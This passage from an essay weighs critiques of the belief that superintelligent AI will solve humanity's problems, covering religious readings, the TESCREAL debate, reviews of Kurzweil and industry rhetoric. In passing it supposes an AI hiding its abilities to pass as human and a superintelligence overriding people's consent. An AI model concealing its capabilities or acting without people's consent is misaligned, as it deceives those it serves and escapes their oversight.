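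*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes a related tradition of "up wing" thinkers, who see technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes and want to enhance intelligence to solve all other problems. Turner can name the people and magazines that link cybernetics to Silicon Valley, but the case for including Saint-Simon and the technocrats depends more on the similarity of their ideas.

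### A secular apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Kurzweil and Moravec, as Geraci reads them |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil powers rule it | Bodies and brains are weak and die |
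| What guarantees victory | God | Evolution and technical progress |
| The world to come | A heavenly kingdom | A universe full of machine intelligence |
| The people in it | Believers in perfect new bodies | Minds living in machines |

Geraci also thinks that such books bring robotics attention and prestige, which help researchers to raise money.

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, makes the comparison more bluntly in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He says atheists can enjoy the comforts of faith if they imagine building a god instead of believing in one. He counts four routes to immortality in the literature on superintelligence: medical nanotechnology, scanned brains, simulations built from other people's memories, and backups kept by whoever runs the simulation we may already live in.

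In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Bess compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who also thought history was moving towards a final goal. Bess says nobody could test such a belief without standing outside history. He also finds no sense of tragedy in Kurzweil, and recalls how close Kennedy and Khrushchev came to nuclear war in 1962.

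Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, calls the outlook an ideology of technological salvation in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He says that it reduces every problem to a technical one, suits companies that want endless growth, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Becker also tests these promises against science, unlike critics who discuss only the believers' motives. He argues, for instance, that radiation, poisonous soil and the lack of breathable air make Mars a hopeless refuge. This is a strong argument against moving to Mars, but someone can accept it and still expect AI to cure most diseases.

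Defenders reply that many of these writers expect disaster. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) says critics confuse two predictions. In one, people merge with technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. In the other, machines surpass people and may destroy them through indifference. He complains that phrases such as "rapture of the nerds" make the second prediction look too silly to discuss.

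Warnings of disaster don't by themselves refute the religious reading, since ancient apocalypses are full of disasters. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, quoted in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), thinks a single secular religion can contain a "clash of eschatologies", or rival beliefs about how the world will end. Geraci's comparison, however, relies on a guaranteed victory. Kurzweil comes close to promising one, but Yudkowsky expects people to fail unless they stop building such machines, much as an engineer might expect a badly designed bridge to fall.

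How believers treat failed predictions is better evidence of faith. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to grade a similar list, and they rated just over 40 per cent as true or weakly true. Kurzweil clearly graded himself generously, but many economists and political commentators do the same, so this does not by itself show religious faith.

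### Why the idea appeals to clever people

In his talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", Ceglowski distinguishes an inside view, which examines an argument on its merits, from an outside view, which looks at the people making it. If strangers in robes come to the door and argue brilliantly that a UFO will land in two years, someone who can't refute them may still reasonably conclude that they belong to a cult. He thinks the enormous stakes, the urgency and the requests for money should make people equally suspicious of arguments about superintelligence.

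He also suggests that the idea appeals to people who are more comfortable with computers than with politics. He quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who told President Obama in 2016 that many young AI researchers thought machines would "just figure it all out for us". This is only Ito's impression, but he knew many such people.

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Q (2005) offers a less insulting explanation. People who work with computers have seen extraordinary progress there and may assume that everything else is changing as fast. But his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader pointed out that he could have downloaded it if the publishing contracts had allowed it.

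The outside view is a useful first test, but it can't replace the inside view. Ceglowski opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Anyone judging them by appearances might have dismissed them as cranks, but they found the answer by calculating. He also describes the alchemists, who were right that one element can turn into another, though wrong about many other things.

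Some of his jokes are arguments against premise 4. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that the Australian army lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. A defender could answer that people found other methods when these failed, since vets put cats into carriers every day and Australia later paid bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months. But those methods didn't require the animals' consent. If a superintelligence treated people the same way, it would overcome the obstacle without solving the problem of consent.

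### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru place singularitarianism in a larger group that they named TESCREAL in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, and cosmists want to spread through space and remake it. Rationalists try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to find the best ways to do good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

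In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand. Torres was writing about people who belonged to several of the seven movements it names at once, and had connected Nick Bostrom to all seven. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

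Gebru and Torres (2024), summarised by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argue that the TESCREAL movements descend from eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to change the population by controlling who had children. A second wave in the 1990s hoped to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society, according to Globaia, a guide to the paper.

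Gebru and Torres give other evidence for grouping the movements together. Many people belong to more than one, and the movements share hopes of utopia and fears of extinction. Prominent members have made racist statements or praised writers known for claims about race and IQ, and billionaires have given the movements large sums. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI hold none of these beliefs.

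They want researchers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes, because makers need to know what a product is for to test it properly, and nobody can write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics. It is also compatible with large benefits from AI, since AlphaFold is the kind of system they recommend.

Jaiswal also says that war, hunger and climate change do not persist simply for lack of intelligence, because solving them requires people to cooperate and institutions to change. This contradicts premise 1, but supporting the claim requires evidence about hunger and war, which the history of eugenics can't provide.

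Critics of the bundle thesis mainly object that it lumps opponents together. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with links to effective altruism, grants that the label identifies assumptions outsiders might miss. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections that would stand out to a medieval peasant.

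Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of these ideas as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become a cyborg, and may give most of her donations to malaria nets. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement between Torres and longtermists is factual. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever her philosophy.

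Torres has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history about half of all children died before the age of 15, while 96 per cent now survive, and that premature babies and many disabled people depend on technology to stay alive.

Other critics come from the left. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discuss their views on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), have called the thesis a conspiracy theory. They agree with some of its criticisms of technology billionaires but say it ignores the progressive wing of each movement.

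The thesis is most accurate as a description of a social network, because many of the same people, donors and institutes appear in several of the movements. It is much weaker as an explanation of what any one member believes. Of the seven movements, only singularitarianism is defined by an expectation of greater-than-human intelligence, and its members disagree about how much good such intelligence would do.

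### What reviewers say Kurzweil leaves out

People who broadly agree with Kurzweil have also criticised his neglect of politics. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, on LessWrong, says that his picture of the future is closer to the truth than most people's, but that the book largely ignores sociology, psychology and politics, which anyone forecasting technology needs to consider. It also says that he chose technologies that fitted his law of accelerating progress and left out others. One commenter points out that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976.

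The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, finding an "anti-politics" in it because Kurzweil hardly considers that governments and companies might use AI to entrench their power. He says the gig economy gives people more flexibility and leisure, and that the impression of stagnant wages is misleading because it leaves out the value of free services such as social media.

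He also predicts that once energy and robots are cheap, fighting over goods will seem as silly as fighting over a PDF. Yet in 2005 he warned of a profound struggle over who may copy what. Companies fight over files in court because copying them is cheap. The comparison also leaves out wars over territory, religion or power, in which neither side is short of goods.

The New Republic is fairer to Ray Kurzweil's technical forecasts than many critics have been, and says that many of his long-range predictions about computing power came true almost exactly. In 1990 he predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and was wrong by only about a year. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a basic Turing test by convincing people that it was human. Many experts laughed, but by 2024 he could say that an AI would have to hide some of its abilities to seem human. His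 record suggests that someone can be very good at forecasting machines but much worse at forecasting what societies will do with them.

### What the claim is used for

Business leaders have used the promise of future intelligence to answer awkward questions about the present. In May 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. He said the company had no idea, and that it had told investors that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he meant it. OpenAI later made money by selling subscriptions and access to its models.

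In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen wrote that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve. This is the strong version of the claim, except that it covers only material problems and replaces intelligence with technology. He also wrote that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. His firm invests in AI companies, which would benefit if governments accepted this argument and did not regulate them.

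Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who also invests in AI, applied the argument to climate change at a conference in Washington in October 2024. He said that countries would miss their climate goals anyway because they weren't organised to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the industry, objects that this makes climate change look like a problem with one technical solution. The chapter argues that this view hides the need for political will, international cooperation, and money to house people who lose their homes.

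Schmidt could point to solar panels, whose price fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s. Because panels became cheap, many countries have built clean power stations without a binding treaty. But the price fell partly because of political decisions by Germany, which subsidised buyers, and China, which supported manufacturers.

AI Now argues that AGI has become an excuse for spending on almost anything, because nobody has to explain how it will solve the problem in question, whereas earlier technical fixes came with an explanation. AI Now compares this to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The American government spent a billion dollars on that programme in the hope of general advances in AI, but the programme missed its own goals.

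AI Now adds that warnings of extinction help companies too, by making their products sound powerful. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that companies use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. Some warnings may well help companies in these ways, especially when they come from people selling AI. It is harder to see how Yudkowsky's warnings help them, because he wants to stop them from building their main product.

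### Whether a suspect origin makes a belief false

A belief may come from religious longing, or make its holders rich, and still be true. Galton founded eugenics, but he also introduced the statistical idea of correlation. Medical researchers use it every day, and they can do so while rejecting his politics because anyone can check the mathematics. A drug company profits when people believe its vaccine works, which is a good reason to demand a trial but not to ignore the result.

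Arguments from origins can also be turned against the people who make them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* claims that Gebru and Torres echo early and mid-twentieth-century theological debates about whether people can build heaven on earth. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong about AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that there is plenty to discuss about Yudkowsky's personality and the politics of AI companies, but that neither settles whether superintelligence is dangerous. They also don't settle whether superintelligence would be useful.

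A claim's origins matter more when it is hard to check and people have to rely on the judgement of those who make it. Few outsiders can judge a forecast about 2045 for themselves. If the forecasters would profit from being believed, or badly want to live for ever, outsiders have good reason to trust them less and look for independent evidence.

The same caution applies to sceptics, whose forecasts about AI have often failed. Ceglowski said in 2016 that breakthroughs in AI depended more on huge collections of data than on better algorithms. A year later, AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without learning from any human games. Ceglowski also called the risks of AI "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of the time, but researchers now run experiments on how training changes a model's values. But he was right that large amounts of data and fairly simple neural networks would take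 AI a long way.

Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. AI's translation of the Bun software in 2026 shows that this is no longer true. AI Now cites scholars who say that AI models can only reflect and remix what people have already made. That claim is hard to reconcile with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. AI Now also cites a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That forecast has not clearly failed, partly because people still disagree about what AGI is.

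These failures strengthen premise 3, that intelligence can rise far above the human level. They give much less support to premise 1, because Morozov's argument does not depend on machines being stupid. An AI that can prove a famous theorem might also design a cheap house for families displaced by floods, but a government would still have to find land and persuade the neighbours to accept the families.
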